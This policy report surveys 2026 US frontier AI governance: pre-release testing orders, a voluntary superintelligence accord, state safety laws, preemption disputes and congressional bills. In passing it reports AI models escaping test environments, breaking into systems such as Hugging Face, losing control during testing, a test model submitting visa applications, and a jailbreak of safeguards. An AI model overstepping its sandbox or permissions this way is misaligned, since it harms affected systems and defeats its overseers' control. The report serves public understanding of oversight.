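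CAISI's work changed less than its name. Anthropic and OpenAI have let the office test their models before release since 2024, and many other leading developers agreed to do the same in 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the original agreements left out some frontier companies and did not require anyone to publish the test results. CAISI also has no statute of its own, though a draft bill would give it one, according to American Action Forum. Until Congress passes such a law, a commerce secretary could probably close the office without congressional approval.

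In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. Most of it aimed to remove obstacles to AI, such as regulation and slow permits for data centers, but it also asked CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a former White House staffer recalls writing about the dangers of frontier AI as part of the work on the plan. That December, Trump followed the plan with an order against state AI laws, according to the law firm DWT (2025). So even when the administration was most hostile to regulation, it wanted someone in the government to examine frontier models.

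### What the June 2026 order requires

In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was so good at finding software flaws that hackers could use it against critical computer networks. The White House began drafting an order on testing. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, a draft from May would have given the government 90 days with each model. Companies objected that this would slow their releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Trump put off signing, and the version he signed on June 2 cut the period to 30 days.

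The text of Executive Order 14409, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out this sequence:

1. The government runs classified tests of a model's hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks, decides whether the model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
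2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with outside partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Every step is voluntary, and a separate clause denies that the order authorizes any compulsory license or approval.

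The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model. The order does not limit how long they can have it before everyone else, so the public could wait much longer. The tests also cover only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that tended to escape its developer's control, would not count as a covered model unless it was also very good at hacking.

CAISI, which is part of NIST, has a smaller role than its history would suggest. The order puts the Treasury, the NSA and a cybersecurity agency in charge and requires them only to consult NIST. The NSA wants access to "all" models, but in August its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*.

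The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as whether a model shares human values, to security against attackers. It warns that the reviews could miss dangers if a major developer declines to take part or if 30 days is too short. Storing sensitive details about many companies' models on government systems would also give hackers a new target.

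### Two companies, three delayed models

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department issued an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using the company's two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials had asked Anthropic to pause the models' release, without success. Anthropic said that to comply with the directive it had to switch both models off for everyone. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the directive apparently followed a report from Amazon of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Officials believed the jailbreak could give people they had not approved access to Fable 5's hacking abilities.

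On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of network defenders and infrastructure companies. The same day, at the administration's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to customers the administration had approved. OpenAI said publicly that this should not become "the long-term default" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). It got what Axios called "the green light" for a broad launch on July 8, delaying the general release by at least 12 days.

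By mid-July the administration was also deciding who got early access to new models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI used to make themselves, according to the CNBC report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official told CNBC that the White House did not give approvals for private companies' releases.

### Does this amount to approval before release?

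Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. They have a point, because developers now have good reason to seek approval before a release. Anthropic turned down a request and lost two products for at least two weeks. OpenAI then complained about a similar request but agreed to it, which suggests it did not feel free to refuse.

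These decisions applied to particular models, however, and did not create a general licensing rule. No law requires developers to apply, there is no published standard for approval, and developers have no deadline or appeal to rely on if officials are slow or unfair. The legal basis is also narrow. Just Security argues that courts would immediately block a compulsory permit system without a plausible statute behind it. The Commerce Department got around this problem by using export law, but that law restricts foreign access, so a company that could reliably check its customers' nationality might have obeyed the same directive and kept selling to Americans.

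The arrangement is therefore closer to an informal veto than to a license. It is unclear how often the government uses it. The best-documented cases come from two companies in a single month, before the administration had finished the framework the order called for. Officials completed that framework in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and who had access to it.

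Adam Conner also wrote *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. The paper makes the fullest case that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. Conner's main fear is that a president could abuse the system by holding back one company's model while approving a competitor's, or by giving one party's national committee early access and denying it to the other. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But this administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether it acted out of caution or retaliation.

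The James Madison Institute, on the other side of politics, has a similar worry that any regulatory choke point will become "a tool of political power" for a later administration. In September, a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish its framework, which mainly large companies had read (Stan 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). This dispute is about how much power a president should have, and it does not closely follow party lines.

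The delays were short. Twelve days is less than half the period the order allows, and very little compared with American companies' lead over Chinese ones. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) still warned that limits on releases threatened to slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. That danger would be greater if the delays grew or companies could not plan for them. By late June, some people in the industry were even yearning for Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Biden's reporting duty involved more paperwork, but a company knew in advance what it had to do and that it could still release its model.

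### The accord, layer by layer

In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trump's next measure, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, went back to relying on promises. He signed it on September 29 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX.

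The two-page accord has four layers, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. This covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and the company should also make sure that its models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
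2. **An internal team.** It checks that the controls and monitoring work, and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** This outsider independently assesses whether the controls work.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from everyone above and make sure that the company deals with the problems.

Each layer of oversight is there because the one before it can fail. If a model breaks out of a test environment, as OpenAI's did in July, the monitoring should catch it at once. If it doesn't, the internal team should find the failure later, as Anthropic found its own break-ins by searching old test records. The auditor should ask whether that search was thorough, and the directors should hear about the break-in even if the managers don't want them to.

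Large American companies have similar layers for their accounts. Congress tightened the rules in 2002, after the accounting fraud at Enron, whose outside auditor had approved its books. Companies must now follow common accounting standards, regulators inspect the auditors, and an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison. The accord has the layers but no common standards, no inspection of auditors by regulators, and no criminal penalties for knowingly false certification.

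### What "morally binding" leaves unenforced

Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is not legally binding. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no mention of consequences for companies that break it. Companies also seem free to choose their evaluators and keep the findings private. An auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient, and outsiders can't check for leniency if the findings stay private. Published accounts of the accord mention no audit result that would require a company to hold back a model.

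Some of the accord's promises could also become enforceable through California's SB 53. If a company wrote the accord's controls into the safety plan that the law requires, it would have to follow them or publicly justify dropping them.

The signatories themselves allowed that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. They promised to act without waiting for that.

### The Super Intelligence Force

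On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to put the accord into practice. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). It has that name because Trump had just ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

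The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days from then, until about February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cyberattacks and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and control over models. It did not discuss new laws or rules at its meeting.

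The task force's most practical project so far is a system for reporting incidents. Emil Michael, a defense official and one of its three vice chairs, is to build a channel for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. That week its leaders told companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated". The task force cannot fine anyone, so enforcement depends on other agencies, and since June companies have known that the Commerce Department may be willing to take strong action.

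According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organization to write safety and security standards. American stockbrokers have such an organization, and it works partly because federal law requires most of them to join and gives a government agency power over it. Without such a law, an AI organization could lose any member that disliked its rules.

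On December 3 the White House published the first deadlines, which the six companies had agreed to. By December 31 each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the September accord had no dates and that the auditors still have no deadline for finishing.

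The deadlines are in a slightly odd order, because companies can hire auditors a month before they have standards to audit against. An auditor who starts early could help write better standards. But each company sets its own minimum, so six companies could pass six different audits, some much easier than others. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are also evolving faster than the methods evaluators use to examine them.

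### Evaluators already inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two of the six companies had arranged access for outsiders before the White House set its deadline. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Since the accord allows an "evaluator" instead of an auditor, these arrangements may already meet the December deadline, in which case the deadline matters mainly for the other four companies.

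METR can publish its reports on Anthropic without the company's consent, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's assessors also publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Some limits are sensible, because a full report might describe a flaw that hackers could use. But readers cannot tell whether a missing passage would have helped hackers or embarrassed the company. Delay is also a problem, since a report published several months late may describe a model the company has already replaced.

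These evaluators still go further than the accord asks, because the public will see at least some of their findings. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to this voluntarily and can presumably end it when the agreements run out.

### How much has really changed since Biden?

The two administrations' methods are much more alike than their language. Five of the six companies in Trump's accord, all but xAI, had made similar promises to Biden in 2023. The office that Biden's administration created still tests models before release. PPC Land calls the logic of Trump's June order "structurally identical" to that of the review he abolished, since both are based on the idea that the government should see powerful models before the public does. The Congressional Research Service also finds broad continuity in relying on voluntary testing and industry partnerships.

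Biden's reporting duty applied to every developer above a threshold, while Trump's order applies only to those that agree. Trump's administration focuses mostly on hacking and other security threats, though the accord is broader. The administration has also used its power over individual companies in a way that Biden's did not. Republicans who object to government review of AI models before release now have to object to a Republican president's policy, which may make a testing law easier to defend within the party. It could also make such a law harder to defend if Republicans decide that Trump is already dealing with the issue.

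### What promises can and cannot secure

Voluntary measures can be adopted quickly. The companies signed the accord three weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation, whereas Congress has not passed a frontier AI law in more than three years of trying. Voluntary measures can also produce real restraint. Lau and colleagues report that in September OpenAI joined Anthropic in pledging to slow down and paused training of its most capable models. Voluntary measures also suit a subject on which the government has few experts of its own. According to Hyperdimensional, this administration probably lacks the technical staff to write a good safety standard soon.

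The accord's promises work best for things companies already have some reason to do, such as sharing news of a new kind of attack or letting the NSA look for flaws that would embarrass everyone. They are weaker when restraint would put a company at a disadvantage, because the accord doesn't penalize a company that races ahead while its rivals slow down. A promise might be enough for companies that would slow down if they knew their rivals would too, but they would need to see each other's audits to know that, and the accord lets companies keep those private.

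Promises also cover only the companies that make them. Amazon and Microsoft were in Biden's first group in 2023 but are not among Trump's six, and a company that reaches the frontier next year will not have made any promises. The next president could also drop the Super Intelligence Force, the June order or the secret framework.

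## How did the dispute over state AI laws cut across party lines?

The dispute over state AI laws set Republican governors and attorneys general against a Republican president. It also divided Democrats, some of whom were ready to override laws that Democrats in their own states had written. The issue is preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Developers want one national rule so that fifty different ones do not slow them down. Opponents fear that Congress would limit the safeguards states can require while requiring very few itself. Congress had not passed any form of preemption by early December 2026, so the only binding American rules written for frontier models are still state laws.

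### How the state laws got lighter

Democrats disagreed about frontier AI rules before Congress took up preemption. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener. Eight California Democrats in Congress urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. In *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) calls this an unusual move. Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed the bill that September and a year later signed SB 53, Wiener's less demanding follow-up bill.

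New York went through the same process with one law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators rewrite it, which they did by March. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley, compares both versions with SB 53.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE Act, first version | RAISE Act, final version |
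|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test for coverage | Model cost over $100 million to train | Developer's revenue over $500 million | Developer spent over $100 million on training frontier models | Developer's revenue over $500 million |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
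| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Special protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Status | Never took effect | In force since January 1, 2026 | Replaced before taking effect | In force from January 1, 2027 |

All four use a threshold of 10^26 training operations. SB 1047 would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely.

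Newsom gave two main reasons for vetoing SB 1047. He said a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. He also said the bill took too little account of whether a model would be used in a high-risk setting. Neither reason explains why SB 53 was acceptable, because it also covers only the largest models and takes no more account of where people use them. The two bills differ in the burden they put on developers. SB 53 has no duty that could delay a release, and its penalties are far smaller. For a model that took $1 billion of computing power to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation that caused harm, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

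Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of SB 53 to lobbying by the technology industry. Hochul said New York's changes were needed because the first version imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That is a fair criticism of a ban on "unreasonable" risk, since a developer could not know in advance what a court would consider unreasonable, but it applies less well to an annual audit, which the legislature also dropped. New York's Senate passed the rewrite by 58 votes to 1, according to AI Law Wiki, so hardly any senator in either party insisted on the stricter version.

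Basing the laws on revenue instead of training costs helps start-ups. SB 1047 would have fully covered a start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing, while the current laws exempt it from their heaviest duties. New York also dropped a clause that covered models trained on a frontier model's answers. Such models can be very capable without using much computing power.

New York's law is still stricter than California's in some ways. A large developer must pay a fee and file a disclosure statement naming certain owners before it can develop or operate a frontier model in the state. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can also write further rules, including new reporting duties, so the law could become considerably stricter without another vote. California gave its agency no such power.

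### SB 53's first year

SB 53's first year produced accusations but no known penalty. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) it was confident it had complied. In September the group said OpenAI had released newer models without risk assessments it had promised to publish, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Both accusations depend on what OpenAI had promised, so a vaguer safety plan would have been harder to break.

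The July break-in at Hugging Face was a more serious test of SB 53, but the state said it fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho. Nobody had died or been injured, and KQED adds that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running at the time.

On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the break-in anyway, using older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and has admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If that is right, a broader reporting duty would have required OpenAI to tell the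 state about the rest.

California had already begun to restore some of the provisions it had removed. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). On September 9, Newsom signed two laws that set criteria for independent verification organizations and create a registry of AI auditors by 2029. Later that month he ordered new safety rules that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). By November his office was describing the next steps as "mandatory safety standards and oversight" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). A federal freeze on state rules in June would have prevented much of this.

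### The 99–1 vote

In May 2025, the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. Budget bills can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but their contents have to concern money. Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, therefore rewrote the ban so that a state would have to stop enforcing its AI laws to get a share of new federal broadband money.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect children online and keep her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version of the ban with exceptions for such laws, but she withdrew her support a day later, after critics said the exceptions were too weak. She then joined Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, in moving to strike the ban from the bill. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican,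 voting to keep it.

The Senate vote to remove the ban is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. Cruz voted for removal but continued to support preemption. Once the compromise had collapsed, senators who still favored preemption had little to gain from voting to keep a ban that was going to be removed anyway. The vote does show that Republicans could not unite behind a ban that offered no federal safeguards in return.

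Republican leaders in the House tried again that autumn, looking for a way to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Trump publicly backed the idea, but opposition from both parties kept preemption out, and by early December the leaders had given up on using that bill.

### What Trump's order could and could not do

Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws on December 11, 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and gives three reasons: fifty sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups; some states require ideological bias in models; and some state laws regulate business beyond the state's borders.

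A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order works indirectly:

- The Justice Department sets up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department lists "onerous" state laws within 90 days, and states on the list lose access to some broadband money. Other agencies consider similar conditions on their grants.
- Two federal commissions look into whether existing federal law, or a new federal disclosure rule, could override state laws.
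- White House advisers draft a preemption law for Congress, which must leave alone state laws on child safety, data centers and the state's own use of AI.

The order has had little effect on frontier safety laws so far. Hochul signed the RAISE Act days after the order, and SB 53 took effect three weeks after the order. The Commerce Department's list was due on March 11, 2026, but the department had not published it when the Justice Department joined its first major case that April, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

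That case is about a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems, the only state law the order names. Elon Musk's xAI had sued to block the law, and the Justice Department argued that it violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Jenner & Block point out that the department's complaint does not mention effects on other states. So the case will not settle whether a state may regulate a model used nationwide, the question that matters most for SB 53.

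A challenge to SB 53 might instead focus on free speech, because the order tells officials to look for laws that unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information. xAI has already called California's training-data law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The information SB 53 requires is much less sensitive, and companies can black out trade secrets.

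The order may have discouraged some states from passing new laws, though this effect would be hard to measure. Illinois went ahead and now has a frontier AI law modeled on California's.

### A bipartisan draft, and the bills after it

The 2025 ban had offered no federal law to replace the state ones. In June 2026, House members Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of such a law with two more members from each party. One of those Democrats was Scott Peters, who had been among the eight Californians against SB 1047.

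The draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but left laws on the use of AI in place, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, large developers would have had to meet federal requirements much like California's and undergo audits. Trahan's office said the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could enforce the new standards. Roll Call noted that the draft itself did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

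This trade looked reasonable on paper because the federal duties were in some respects stricter than the state ones. But other House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labor unions and consumer groups objected too, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Brad Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, had already run advertisements in Massachusetts against preemption. Carson said the draft would turn the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling.

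Three years is also a long time in AI. GPT-4 was the leading model three years before the draft, and the July 2026 incidents came a month after the draft. A state legislature that could not respond to those incidents until 2029 would have had to wait for Congress, which has been much slower than California's legislature.

Preemption came up again in September, in the Senate talks between Cruz, John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that their draft would have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text.

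By early December the leading proposals had moved away from preempting state laws. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act would all let stronger state laws stand. Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, which gave them less reason to offer preemption in advance. But they still need Republican votes in the Senate, and preemption is one of the few things they could offer in return, so it may well come back.

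### Who opposes preemption, and why

Opponents of federal preemption of state AI laws agree on very little else. In May 2025, forty attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to drop the House's ban on such laws. The next month seventeen Republican governors did the same, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who used to be Trump's press secretary. Many of these governors would have objected to Washington taking over almost any subject that states regulate, so their opposition doesn't necessarily mean they think frontier AI is dangerous.

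Attorneys general have a more practical interest because they bring the lawsuits. On June 1, 2026, Florida's Republican attorney general made his state the first to sue OpenAI, accusing the company of putting children at great risk, according to SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). After the Hugging Face break-in, fifteen attorneys general led by Iowa's told OpenAI to preserve evidence. Park reports in Forkast News that all fifteen were Republicans. California's Democratic attorney general sued OpenAI over the same incident, while Republican officials in Texas, Florida and Utah were also preparing to confront the company.

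Preemption might also weaken attorneys general less than they fear, because California's suit and many consumer cases rest on general laws not written for AI, while the June draft covered only laws specifically about developing AI. How much power they would lose depends on how broadly courts interpret that category.

Child-safety groups want states to be able to regulate chatbots, and they have more influence with Republicans than groups that warn about extinction do. Trump's order exempts child-safety laws from its proposed preemption, apparently to win these groups over. Blackburn's reversal suggests that such an exemption works only if it is very clear. The groups were still cooperating with AI safety advocates in November 2026. That month, the child-safety group Heat Initiative, Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI together sued five AI developers over systems that could spread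 bioweapons and cyberattacks, according to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026).

Most Democrats in Congress have another reason to oppose preemption. They do not trust this administration to enforce whatever replaces the state laws. That objection could weaken under a different president, but privacy advocates are less likely to change their position. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

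A coalition like this can block a bill much more easily than it can pass one. Its members could not easily agree on a federal safety law, and a bill that satisfied two or three of the groups might split the coalition.

### The case for one national standard

The best argument for a national standard is that developers train one frontier model and release it to the whole country at once, so the strictest large state can end up setting the rule for everyone. If New York had kept its ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk, a developer would have had to win over New York's regulator or give up one of its largest markets, and voters in Ohio would have had no say in that decision.

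The federal government is also better placed to judge the risks these laws address. It has classified knowledge of biological and nuclear weapons, along with CAISI's experience testing models, and no state has either. Only the federal government can agree on rules with China.

The argument about paperwork is weaker, because the heaviest duties in the frontier laws apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue and so have little effect on the start-ups that Trump's order is meant to protect. Compliance would cost a company about $14 million a year if all fifty states passed a law as burdensome as the highest estimate for New York's early bill, about $280,000 a year, and no work for one state counted toward another. That is just under 3 percent of revenue for a company at the threshold and far less for OpenAI or Google.

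So far the states have also copied one another. New York took its definitions of a frontier model and a catastrophic risk almost word for word from California. Where the deadlines differ, a developer can satisfy both states by meeting the shorter one. Neither state yet requires what the other forbids, but such a conflict could arise as New York's new office writes its rules and California builds its own system for auditors. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed California's auditing laws for this reason, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

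Defenders of state laws add that states produce evidence Congress can use. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, argues that nobody yet knows which safeguards work and that California's experience can inform a federal law. SB 53's failure to cover the Hugging Face break-in is already a useful example. If Congress had copied SB 53 into federal law in 2025 and barred states from going further, the federal law would have had the same gap.

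The arguments for national rules and for state experiments are both sound, but they apply to different federal laws. A strong national standard would make most state frontier laws unnecessary, while a ban on state laws without a national standard would leave nothing in their place. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

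California and New York have already written a version of that condition into their laws. A developer can meet either state's duty to report incidents by following a federal rule that the state finds equivalent or stricter. If Congress extended this approach to safety plans and audits, companies could follow a single rule in practice. They would probably still prefer preemption, because the states would otherwise decide whether the federal rule was good enough.

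## What would the frontier AI bills in Congress require?

The three leading frontier AI bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have outsiders evaluate the most advanced models, and let the government block a dangerous one. They differ most over models that nobody has found to be dangerous. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer release such a model without permission, while the MONITOR Act would require approval first. The SAFE AI Act would add government tests before the developer could use the model in-house, and it could limit how fast a company's models improve. Congress has passed none of the bills, and any that members have introduced will lapse on January 3, so they matter mainly as starting points for 2027.

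### The bills and their sponsors

| Bill | Sponsors | Models covered | Who tests | Power to block | Liability and fines | Start | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Over 10^26 operations | Energy Department | Yes, before deployment | At least $1 million a day | 90 days | In committee since September 2025 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | A cybersecurity agency decides | Nobody | Shutdown orders in emergencies | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order | After the agency's rules | Introduced July 2026 |
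| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | July: three from each party. November: Trahan (D), no Republican | Over 10^26 operations (July) | Private verifiers | Emergency orders (July) | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an order (July) | In stages, from 6 months to 18 or more (July) | Introduced July 2026, revised November |
| SAFE AI Act | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | Frontier models | Government evaluators | Yes | Civil penalties, plus liability for a model's unintended actions | Emergency orders almost at once, most of the rest after 18 months | Discussion draft, December 2026 |
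| MONITOR Act | Schiff (D) | Most advanced models | Private verifiers | Yes, approval needed before release | — | — | Introduced December 2026 |
| Senate draft | Thune (R), Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Most advanced models | In dispute | Yes, with a challenge in court | Duty of care | — | Never published |

FRONTIER grew out of the 269-page discussion draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework proposed so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so much state law. The draft's frontier provisions became a bill within seven weeks, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the LessWrong forum. The figures for FRONTIER below come from this July bill. Trahan's November revision keeps the basic structure but does not override stronger state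 laws. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the revision, though Hashim and colleagues report that the two are still talking.

SAFE and MONITOR are much newer. SAFE's sponsors released its text on December 2, according to Targeted News Service, and Schiff introduced MONITOR the next day. Of the three bills, only SAFE currently has sponsors from both parties.

Even bills that get through committee can stall. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

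### Earlier and narrower bills

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is the oldest in the table and among the strictest. Under the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, would test advanced AI systems for dangerous behavior. The program would have to start within 90 days, according to *S. 2938*, a summary by the bill tracker Legisletter. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that developers could not deploy a system until it met the program's safety criteria.

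The bill's more modest stated purpose is to give Congress "empirical data" for later decisions about regulation. The department would have to recommend a permanent oversight system within 360 days. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, an analysis by MIRI, a research institute that warns about superintelligence, notes that the options include licensing, a new agency and even nationalization.

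Testing AI systems before legislating is a sensible response to the complaint that Congress does not know enough to write good rules. The weak point is the 90-day deadline, because if the department were not ready by then, a ban on deploying untested systems would hold up every new frontier model, including safe ones.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require much less. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in some emergencies, such as a loss of control. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) adds that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law would cover.

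A kill switch hardly slows development until someone uses it, but it only helps if somebody notices the problem. Hugging Face reported the July break-in a week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. A kill switch also can't shut down copies that other people have downloaded or stolen.

Several smaller bills would mainly gather or share information:

- A House bill from June would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).
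- The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how far AI systems can do AI research by themselves, according to Rep. Whitesides.
- A bill from Schiff and the Indiana Republican Jim Banks would help AI companies share information about security threats such as distillation by foreign rivals, according to Sen. Adam Schiff (2026).

These requirements would hardly slow anyone down, and regulators would need the same information to enforce the stricter bills. For example, a regulator cannot limit automated AI research without some way to measure it.

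### What became of the Senate draft

The draft bill with the most powerful sponsors has never been made public, but Reuters reported that it would impose a "duty of care". The Senate bill addresses catastrophic risk, and John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were leading negotiations on it in September, according to Stan.

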